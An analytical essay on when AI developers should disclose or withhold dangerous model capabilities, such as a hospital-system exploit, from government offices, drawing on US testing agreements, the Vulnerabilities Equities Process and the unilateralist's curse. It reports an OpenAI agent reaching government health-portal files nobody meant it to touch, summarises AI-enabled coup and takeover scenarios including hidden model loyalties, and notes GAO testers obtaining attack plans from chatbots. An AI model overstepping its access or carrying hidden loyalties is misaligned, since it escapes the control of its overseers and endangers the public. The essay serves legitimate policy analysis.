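# When AI developers should withhold dangerous capabilities or deployments from partner governments

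## What a developer can withhold, and from which part of a government

Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually learn what a new model can do before anyone else does, and some of what they learn is dangerous. A model may be able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, or weaken the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets. These developers also work with governments through contracts, testing agreements and regular briefings, so they have to decide what to tell those partner governments, what to let them use, and when. In the United States, where most leading developers have their headquarters, the rules on this are largely voluntary, and the government changed them several times in 2026.

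Suppose a lab finds, a few weeks before release, that its new model can break into an operating system used by hospitals, banks and ministries worldwide. An intelligence agency in the lab's own country wants to know more, because it would like to read foreign computers that run the system. A cyber-defence agency wants the flaw repaired. An allied government, whose own hospitals run the system, wants the details and a chance to try the model. The lab would do better to decide on each request separately, because it can share some things without sharing others, and those asking want them for different purposes.

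### The things a lab can give or keep

At a minimum, the lab can disclose only that the model can get into this system, and withhold access to the capability itself. Defenders can then bring forward upgrades and watch for intrusions, but anyone else who learns that a flaw exists also has more reason to look for it. The public learned roughly this much in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of encryption weaknesses that labs had privately reported. An official declined to name the labs, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

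Technical details reveal more, such as which component fails and on what input, and may include a working exploit. They are enough for an engineer to write a repair or an attacker to mount an attack without further use of the model.

Access to the model is more valuable than any single finding because the user can keep looking for flaws. Normally the lab keeps the model on its own servers and the agency sends requests over a network, so the lab can log what the agency does and cut the connection. Public versions of these models refuse many requests related to hacking or weapons, and a tester who gets only refusals learns how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do without them. For that reason, developers frequently give US government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security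 Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An agency that wanted to use the model for an attack would also want these versions.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model independently, train away its safeguards and keep the result permanently, and the lab can't monitor what they do or revoke their access. The main American order on the subject is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites labs to give the government "access" to certain models but does not mention weights. Some government testing may still require a copy of them, because NIST's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and a model can hardly run on an isolated classified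 network without a copy of the weights on it. A lab would then want to know who controls that copy.

A lab can also give notice that it plans to deploy a model, whether to customers or for its own use. Notice lets an agency prepare without giving it a tool that could break into computer systems. A lab can also report incidents, such as a model gaining access to a system that nobody meant it to touch. Such incidents can take months to become public. Australian officials disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a government health portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

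For the lab in the example, the seven items come apart like this:

| What the lab gives | What the recipient can do with it | What the recipient still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fact that the model can break in | Watch the system, bring forward upgrades | The flaw itself |
| Technical details of the flaw | Repair it, or attack with it | The means to find the next one |
| Access to the model with its safeguards on | Try ordinary uses and permitted defensive work | The model's full ability |
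| Access to a version with fewer safeguards | Measure or use the full ability | Use that the lab cannot see or stop |
| The weights | Run and alter the model alone | The lab's own test results and plans |
| Notice of a planned deployment | Prepare, or object before the date | The model and any account of its abilities |
| News of an incident | Check its own systems, warn others | Knowledge of the model beyond that event |

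A lab that is unsure has a reason to share little at first, because it can later withdraw access but not a fact, an exploit or a copy of the weights.

### One government, several roles

What a government would do with a capability depends on its role in relation to the lab, and most governments that deal with labs have more than one role.

Some government offices test AI models for safety. The US office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023. Testers want the model before release and with few safeguards, but they don't particularly need a working attack on a hospital.

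Cyber defenders need nearly the reverse. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 directs it to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and to join the Treasury and the NSA in a clearinghouse that checks reported software flaws and gets patches out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations on defence and helps them respond to attacks. Such an agency wants the technical details of a known flaw early, and may never need the model that found it. It does need a model to search for undiscovered flaws. The order also calls on CISA to arrange access to advanced models, where appropriate, for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

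A government can also be a military or intelligence customer. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, covers both documents. It describes the executive order's review as time for agencies to probe models for offensive as well as defensive cyber uses, so even the review is not purely about safety.

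The federal government has mostly refrained from regulating AI developers. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Despite this voluntary approach, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 2026 a new White House task force declared that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

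A lab's home government, the one whose law it operates under, can also control exports and so decide what other governments get. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

These roles are not always held by separate agencies. The NSA is the clearest case, because it both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *La NSA se prépare déjà à l’informatique quantique* lists signals intelligence, cryptography, the analysis of vulnerabilities and defensive operations as parts of a single mission. Until the operating system flaw in the example is fixed, it is useful to the agency's intelligence side and a danger to its defensive side, and a lab that contacts the NSA cannot easily tell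 which side it is dealing with. Britain has a similar arrangement, since the National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

Executive Order 14409 also gives the NSA's director the lead in judging which models count as "covered frontier models", the category that the government asks to see early, against a classified benchmark that the agency helps to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already hold clearances and take no money from the labs. That would help with measurement errors, but it would do less to separate the roles, because cleared agencies would still make the final decision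 and the NSA might still use what it learned.

AI companies now also deal with a government body that mixes roles by design. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate those dealings, among other things. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The first three are, roughly, an intelligence customer, a regulator and a military customer.

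"The government" is rarely one recipient, and a developer's relations with its parts can differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes how Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while in litigation after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. A lab in that position can reasonably be open with one office and guarded with another, provided the first does not pass everything to the second.

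### What the testing agreements provide

CAISI's agreements are the most developed of the arrangements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remained unreleased. Meta had not signed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was still pressing the company to submit its models.

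What a lab shows CAISI may reach other parts of the government. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part, and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays another report, of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think that the closeness could bring the centre attention and money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has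 no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its testing agreements use the older name.

Executive Order 14409 adds a second voluntary scheme to these agreements. A lab can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The Federal Register text makes this access subject to appropriate rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. The rule on use probably matters most for the lab in the example, because a strict version could stop testers from handing the model to colleagues who want to use it for attacks.

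Outsiders cannot check how strict the framework is. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished in September. There are also no public criteria for who may become a trusted partner.

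The order's clock also runs backwards from a planned release. A model that a lab uses only inside its own offices never starts it.

Six companies, including Meta, have signed a separate White House accord on the labs' own monitoring. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting in December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month. None of the milestones from that meeting gives a government access to a model.

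AISI also relies on developers' goodwill. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that AISI has long-standing arrangements to test models from major developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his letter.

None of this requires the lab in the example to disclose the capability. Under the American schemes, testers may find it themselves if the lab takes part and they look in the right place. But neither the executive order nor NIST's account of its agreements includes a duty to report what the lab's own staff have already found.

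### Withholding, delaying and lying

A lab that shares the details of a flaw only with the company that can repair it gives no government an advantage over another. Withholding from one government is different, because somebody else has what that government lacks. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations. In September 2026 it launched the later Mythos 5.1 to a set of organisations that were all in the United States, and for the first time Britain's AISI got no access to an Anthropic model before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* treats this as compliance with a White House request, whereas Business Standard says that Anthropic gave no explanation. The difference matters for judging Anthropic, since a lab may withhold a model by its own decision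 or on behalf of its home government, but AISI lacked access either way.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay giving AISI new models until US authorities had tested them. A short delay may do little harm, but AISI usually tests models before release, so if the American review finishes only on release day, the delay has the same effect as a refusal. The administration has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that The Straits Times carried, though the White House had not confirmed this at the time.

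Lying is worse than any of these because it keeps an agency from responding to what it doesn't know. An agency that hears "we won't tell you" knows it is missing information, so it can press the lab, run its own tests, use whatever legal powers it has, or assume the worst and prepare. It does none of that if it hears "we found nothing." Literally true answers can have the same effect and then belong with lying, for instance when a lab hands over a weakened model and lets the testers think it is the one customers will get.

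Silence about a capability's existence is harder to classify. The lab has said nothing false, but the agency plans as if the capability did not exist and cannot ask about something it has never heard of. A lab therefore needs a better reason to withhold the fact that a capability exists from a government than to keep the exploit back, even though the exploit is far more dangerous to hand over.

Whether a lab has such a reason depends partly on what grounds it has to trust this particular office to keep the secret and respect any limits it accepts. The office's purpose also matters, because the same exploit can help an engineer repair the operating system or help a spy who wants the flaw left open. Timing matters too, because the flaw stays open while the lab waits to disclose it, but each person who learns of it before the repair is ready could leak it or use it.

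## Whether the company or the elected government should decide

All of this assumes that the lab should decide, but many people think it shouldn't. The disagreement became public in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Most of the commentary on that dispute applies equally to the lab that has found a way into hospital computers.

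### The case for deferring to the government

The case for deference is that elected governments, not companies, are responsible for defence and public safety. A company that vetoes a government's use of a capability isn't accountable to voters, and it knows less than officials do about the threats they face. On this view, the company should disclose what it has found and supply what the government asks for.

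Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the point about defence furthest. In a passage quoted in Gruber (2026), he compared AI to nuclear weapons and argued that if a private company had developed those and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the US would have had every incentive to destroy the company. The historical record partly supports him. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how states kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing one powerful technology after another, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. But Thompson's argument is mostly a prediction about what governments will do. It gives a lab a reason to be careful, but doesn't show that the government has a right to whatever the lab has made.

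The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. Yascha Mounk points out in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that nuclear weapons are of little use for spying on a country's own citizens or manipulating public opinion. AI is good at both, so citizens have a reason to want limits on their government's control of AI that they didn't have with nuclear weapons.

Responsibility for defence also does not normally entitle a government to any product it wants. Dean Ball, Mounk's guest and the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, notes in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that defence contracts routinely restrict where and how the military may use what it buys. He also imagines the military telling Google to sell it individual search records from around the world or face blacklisting, and sees no difference in principle between that and the threat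 to Anthropic. A legislature can take away a company's freedom to refuse, and Congress has partly done so through the Defense Production Act. Pentagon officials considered using the Act to compel Anthropic, according to CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud*. But a company can challenge a statutory order in court, and an official's ultimatum carries less authority because no legislature has approved it.

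Hospitals in many countries run the flawed operating system, and many of those countries have elected governments equally responsible for their own patients. The lab's home government can make the lab obey its laws, but its responsibility for public safety gives it no better claim to a warning than its allies have.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson objects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom he calls "unaccountable", can restrict on his own what the company's models are used for. *What are you going to do, stop me?*, on the personal blog Birchtree, replies that Congress has passed no law on military uses of AI, so the Pentagon was asserting executive power rather than carrying out a decision by elected representatives. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, thinks neither side has much of a mandate. She argues that a handful of executives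 and officials are deciding in private, while 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 63% want a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards exist.

These replies weaken the argument about accountability but don't refute it. Voters can replace a president and Congress can withhold money, but the public has no comparable power over a lab's chief executive. This matters much more when a request is public and rests on a statute than when it is secret and rests on an official's preference, because a lab that refuses a statutory request is overriding something voters had a say in. Thompson's own remedy was new laws and stronger accountable oversight.

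Officials know things that the lab doesn't, such as what an adversary is planning and which hospital networks foreign spies have already entered. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, feared that the military would come to rely on a model and then be hindered by the company's restrictions in an urgent situation. CBS News reports that officials gave Anthropic the example of a ballistic missile heading for the United States. The lab also knows things that officials don't. A source told CBS that Claude was not reliable enough to make final targeting decisions without human judgment. Each side needs what the other knows. This is a strong argument for telling the government that a capability exists, because an official who has never heard of a software flaw can't connect it with an intrusion she is already tracking. It is a weaker argument for handing the capability over, because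 officials could instead describe the threat to the lab and let it help.

If the case for deferring to the elected government is as strong as it first appears, it is hard to justify keeping AI companies private. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, accepts that conclusion and likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, objects that a government project would struggle to raise enough capital, or to employ the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of the research staff at leading labs. This practical objection doesn't settle whether a government has the right to take over, but it does suggest that a sensible government would leave the labs some discretion.

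### The case for a right to withhold

A supplier may refuse to take part in a serious wrong. Most people accept this for individuals. A locksmith, for example, may decline to show a customer how to open the lock on the house next door if he suspects the customer means to rob it. A lab is often more closely involved than the locksmith, because when it runs the model on its own servers, it processes every request the agency sends and so takes part in the operation while it is happening.

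The standard answer, which a defence official gave to CBS News, is that legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user. That may settle who is liable in court, but a company that knowingly helped could still share the blame.

A better objection is that refusing may change nothing. Semafor reported that OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks the same day the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic. Someone who cares only about outcomes should give refusal little weight in such a case, though OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A newly discovered capability is different because the government may have no other supplier for some months. Refusal then has real effects, and the lab bears more responsibility whether it refuses or agrees.

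Executives might also call any policy they dislike a serious wrong. Ball separates technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer can say that it hasn't certified a jet above a certain altitude, but it sounds odd for it to forbid the air force to fly there. He thinks that companies probably shouldn't set policy limits and that the military probably shouldn't accept them, although no law rules them out and the administration had accepted Anthropic's. On this view, a lab has a strong case when it reports that its model isn't reliable enough for a task, and a weaker one when it objects to the task itself. It should probably object only to tasks that people of very different politics would recognise as wrong.

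Defenders of withholding also argue that the law lags behind what AI makes possible. In the Persuasion interview, Ball gives surveillance as an example. US agencies generally need a warrant to wiretap someone, but they can buy data from commercial vendors, and analysing it doesn't count as surveillance under the relevant laws. The cost of analysis protected most people, since nobody would pay an analyst to follow an ordinary family. An agency with millions of AI agents can do this analysis for almost nothing, without any change in the law.

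Semafor took the opposite view of the Pentagon case, arguing that a contract for "all lawful uses" would already have excluded domestic surveillance by the military because it is illegal. Ball's example shows why that isn't enough, since the bulk analysis that worries people may be lawful. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the department's promise to obey the law offers little assurance because, in the essay's view, the department routinely ignores the law.

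Ball agrees in principle that the answer is to pass a better law, but thinks that in practice people who want something done within a few years no longer treat legislation as their main plan. This explains why labs resort to contract terms, but it doesn't make such terms a good way to govern. A company that fills a gap in the law should at least say which gap it is filling, and defer to the legislature once it has addressed that gap.

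The last argument for withholding is that some harms are permanent, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat's case illustrates. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how he realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. He left the Manhattan Project, but he couldn't take back what he had told his colleagues.

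Withholding can also do permanent harm. If criminals find the hospital flaw while the lab hesitates, some patients may die. Rotblat's fear was reasonable given what he knew at the time, since a Germany with the only atomic bomb would have been a catastrophe. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a reason for caution about both sharing and withholding. It favours waiting only where the lab can still change its mind later and the harm from the delay would be acceptable.

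### Why concealment needs a stronger reason

These arguments justify refusing to supply a capability much better than they justify hiding it. A developer that warns a cyber-defence agency about a vulnerability in hospital computers is not taking part in an attack. If anything, the gap between law and technology is a reason against secrecy, because legislators can't regulate something they don't know about. Only the argument from permanence also supports secrecy, because a developer can't take back information once it has shared it.

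An open refusal also leaves officials free to contest it or find another supplier, and lets the public judge who was right. When a lab conceals the capability, only the lab can judge its decision, and if it decides badly, nobody else finds out until the harm occurs. That is a good reason to ask for a stronger justification for concealment than for open refusal.

Such justifications exist. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because once people know that a nuclear bomb is possible, they know that the effort to build one is worth making. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be hazardous, since an attacker has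 countless options and benefits from knowing which of them the defenders fear most. For the lab in the example, the exploit is hazardous data, and the fact that a model can break into the operating system is a hazardous idea.

Secrecy can also backfire. An adversary who notices an effort to hide something may infer that it is valuable and look harder. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He doesn't weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so his categories don't settle whether a lab should stay silent. They mostly support telling fewer people and telling them less. To justify telling nobody in any government, a lab would have to believe that every office it could approach is more likely to leak or exploit the fact than to act on the warning. That is possible, but it is a strong assumption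 to make about every government.

### Concentrated power, public and private

Both people who want labs to resist governments and people who want governments to control labs often fear that a small group will use AI to escape everyone else's control. In an essay that CBS News quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies have safeguards against turning their armed forces and spies on their own people, but that AI might get around these safeguards because it needs "so few people to operate".

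*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that check would disappear. The report describes three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could give models a hidden loyalty, which the models would carry into the army and the civil service. Or a small group, in a company or a government, could have sole access to AI with decisive abilities in areas such as hacking, strategy or weapons design.

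A lab's decision about disclosure can create or prevent sole access to a capability. If the lab gives its hacking model to one intelligence agency and tells nobody else, the agency gains a power that the legislature and the courts don't know about. If the lab tells no government at all, its own executives have that power. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing capabilities among several independent parties and being open about what systems can do. Leicht expects states to tighten their control over AI, and he also wants security measures that spread some power as well as concentrating it. These recommendations are in tension with the advice to tell fewer people. The two are easiest to reconcile when the lab shares only knowledge, because a second or third body can learn that a capability exists, and who has it, without being able to use it.

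One reader of the report argued on the forum LessWrong that a coup by humans would also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check, so systems with their own goals would have an unusually good opportunity to take over. If this is right, secret and exclusive access to AI is dangerous even to the people who have it. The reader conceded that if the AI handed power back to the plotters, this would be some evidence that it does what people tell it.

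### When several labs know the same thing

Suppose now that five developers, instead of one, independently find the same dangerous capability, that it would be better to keep it secret, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that all five keep it secret is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one discloses it is 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has probability *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, *p* is about 16%, and with four agents the chance is about one half. This happens even though no agent is selfish or biased,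 because the outcome depends on the most optimistic agent, who is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group.

The 41% figure depends on labs making errors independently. Labs hire from the same pool and read each other's papers, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. If they always coincided, the figure would fall back to 10%.

The curse also applies to silence when an action needs everyone's consent, because any one party can block it. Bostrom and his colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example, and point out that the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If the five labs issue a warning only when all of them consent, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will withhold 41% of the warnings they should give. The same can happen inside a company. If a security chief, a lawyer, a policy head and a chief executive can each stop a disclosure,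 and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the company will withhold 34% of the disclosures it should make.

With a 10% chance of error in either direction, and independent errors, the possible rules compare like this:

| Who decides | Chance of revealing what should stay secret | Chance of losing a warning that should go out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lab, which alone knows | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five labs can disclose | 41% | 0.001% |
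| All five must agree to disclose | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

A lab should therefore work out which of these cases applies before it draws any lesson from the unilateralist's curse. If rivals probably know the same thing and any of them could publish it, the lab should hesitate to publish. If only the lab knows, or a warning requires its consent, no one else will correct the mistake if it wrongly stays silent.

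Majority voting does well in the table, as it does in the paper, but it requires the labs to tell each other what they know, and whether to share that information may be the question in dispute. Without talking to other labs, a lab can partly correct for the curse by asking whether it would still disclose if it learned that every other lab in its position had chosen silence. In one version of the model, the estimated benefit needed to justify acting rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and 1 with four.

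Bostrom and his colleagues also suggest deferring to existing institutions, such as laws, that take the decision away from individual agents, which partly supports deferring to a government. But they note that if each agent defers to its own country's law, the same problem reappears between countries, because the nation that most favors the initiative is the most likely to allow it. If several governments know of the operating system flaw, the one most eager to use it in an attack will decide whether hospitals in every country are put at risk.

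Not everyone accepts the paper's conclusion. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that an agent who allows for her own fallibility can avoid much of the curse, so people are wrong to treat it as a flaw that affects all agents. The original paper's correction for lone agents also depends on them allowing for their own fallibility. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further, citing the original paper's admission that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on the leak might have included outsiders. The second reply matters here because the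 patients whose hospitals run the software also have a stake in the decision, and neither the labs nor the agencies can be sure of voting as those patients would.

### Checks on both the company and the executive

A legislature could decide in advance what labs must disclose and to whom, which would answer much of the complaint about accountability. Amodei has himself published a five-part proposal for AI legislation, according to the newsletter thezvi. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, worries that democratic oversight moves too slowly for the technology. But Congress can investigate without a new law. Kornbluh reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, posed as attackers and asked four leading chatbots for help with a bombing and with sabotaging the electricity grid. They got workable plans in under 12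 hours each time. Legislators can therefore get technical evidence without relying on the executive or the labs, at least about models already on the market.

Courts can decide whether an agency has the authority it claims and whether a company has broken a duty. But they act only when somebody brings a case, so they can do little about a capability that nobody outside the lab has heard of.

Independent evaluators can look at models before release. Ball wants private bodies to do much of the work of verifying safety claims, partly because he thinks a single licensing agency would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure. Thezvi also reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Embedded evaluators make concealment harder, but a lab that can choose and dismiss them keeps much control over what they see. They also have no more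 mandate than the lab to decide which government should get a capability.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both labs and national governments. Such an assembly might set general rules well, such as how long a lab may keep a flaw secret, but it would be poorly suited to deciding about a particular flaw, because its members would first have to learn what the flaw is.

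The most promising recipient for a single secret finding is probably a body whose members have security clearance but run no operations, such as the intelligence committees of Congress or Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee. A lab that has refused an agency's request could tell such a committee that the capability exists, what the agency wanted and why the lab said no. The committee could then question both sides, and it would have no means of using the capability to attack anyone. But these committees are small, depend heavily on the agencies they oversee for information, and can tell voters little of what they learn. Each also answers to only one country's voters, so a warning to Congress would not help protect a hospital in Manchester unless someone passed it on.

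## When a government can be trusted with a dangerous capability

If the lab decides to tell someone in government about the flaw that lets it into the hospital operating system, it has to work out which offices it can trust. That depends on whether an office would use the flaw to attack or spy, whether it can keep the flaw secret, whether law and outside oversight bind it, and whether it keeps its promises.

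A government can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. An intelligence agency may guard secrets well and still intend to exploit the flaw. A small cyber-defence office may have no wish to attack anyone, but keep its reports in a database that foreign hackers can get into. A ministry may be honest and careful, but legally required to pass the report to its country's spies. The lab's response should depend on which answer is bad. If it doubts only an office's ability to keep secrets, it can tell the office to expect an urgent patch and leave out the details. If it doubts the office's intentions, it can tell the software's maker first, so that work on the repair starts before the office learns of the flaw.

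### How the United States decides whether to exploit a flaw

American agencies have a formal procedure for choosing between attack and repair, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). It covers zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. The government created the process in 2010 and published a revised charter in 2017. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

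1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the secretariat, and recommends disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their own operations, offensive or defensive.
4. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
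5. If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to withhold, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw.

The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may exploit the flaw.

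In deciding whether to disclose a software flaw, the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process weighs how much of a threat the flaw poses and whether the government could use it (SiliconANGLE, 2017). It also weighs the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. The 2017 charter tells the board to put the public's interest first unless there is an "overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The White House argued at the time that the process deserved confidence partly because agencies with protective missions take part in the discussions.

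The listed factors are harder to weigh than they look. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who runs Luta Security, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging the risk of a flaw. Even Microsoft struggles, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines, and it doesn't know how many. The board would face the same problem with a flaw in hospital computers.

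Agencies don't have to submit a zero-day to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government supplied it under a memorandum of understanding, though they must report such exclusions to the board's chair. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* that these agreements are reportedly very common in the trade.

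This exception could work against a careful lab, which would want a confidentiality agreement before giving an agency the details of the hospital flaw. Once the agreement was signed, the agency might treat the flaw as exempt from review and keep it secret for as long as it liked. The lab could prevent this by stating in the agreement that it will tell the software's maker about the flaw by a fixed date, whatever the agency prefers.

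Officials have long said that more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process are disclosed, but they have published numbers for only one year. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new and 10 were flaws that the board had chosen to keep secret in earlier years. The appendix does not include the number of flaws withheld. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that the NSA held dozens of zero-days, while most of his audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds or more (Fortune, 2016).

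If the 90% described first reviews, agencies would have withheld about three flaws in 2023 alongside their 29 new disclosures. But ten flaws left the stock of withheld flaws that year through disclosure alone. For the stock to stay the same size, agencies would have to withhold at least ten new flaws a year, which would mean disclosing at most 74% on first review. One year may be unrepresentative, and the 90% may include flaws that agencies disclose eventually, but that can take years. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of zero-days available to the government generally lasted seven years or more. So a lab shouldn't read the 90% as a nine in ten chance that the software's maker hears promptly. That chance is probably lower for the hospital flaw than for most, because it would be so useful to a spy.

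### What changed for flaws that AI finds

The VEP suits agencies that deal with dozens of zero-days a year. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for workplaces, according to ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*. That is about six times the number the government disclosed through the VEP in all of fiscal 2023. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since most flaws are useless to an attacker. Jay Gazlay, who works on vulnerability management at CISA, said in October that most "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. But if agencies use such models to search foreign software for flaws, even a small useful fraction could overwhelm a board that debates flaws one at a time.

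Keeping a flaw secret has also become riskier. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic and Google both say someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw. And the agencies run vulnerable software themselves. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 an internal NSA communications system went down while the agency was patching a flaw that researchers had found with heavy help from AI.

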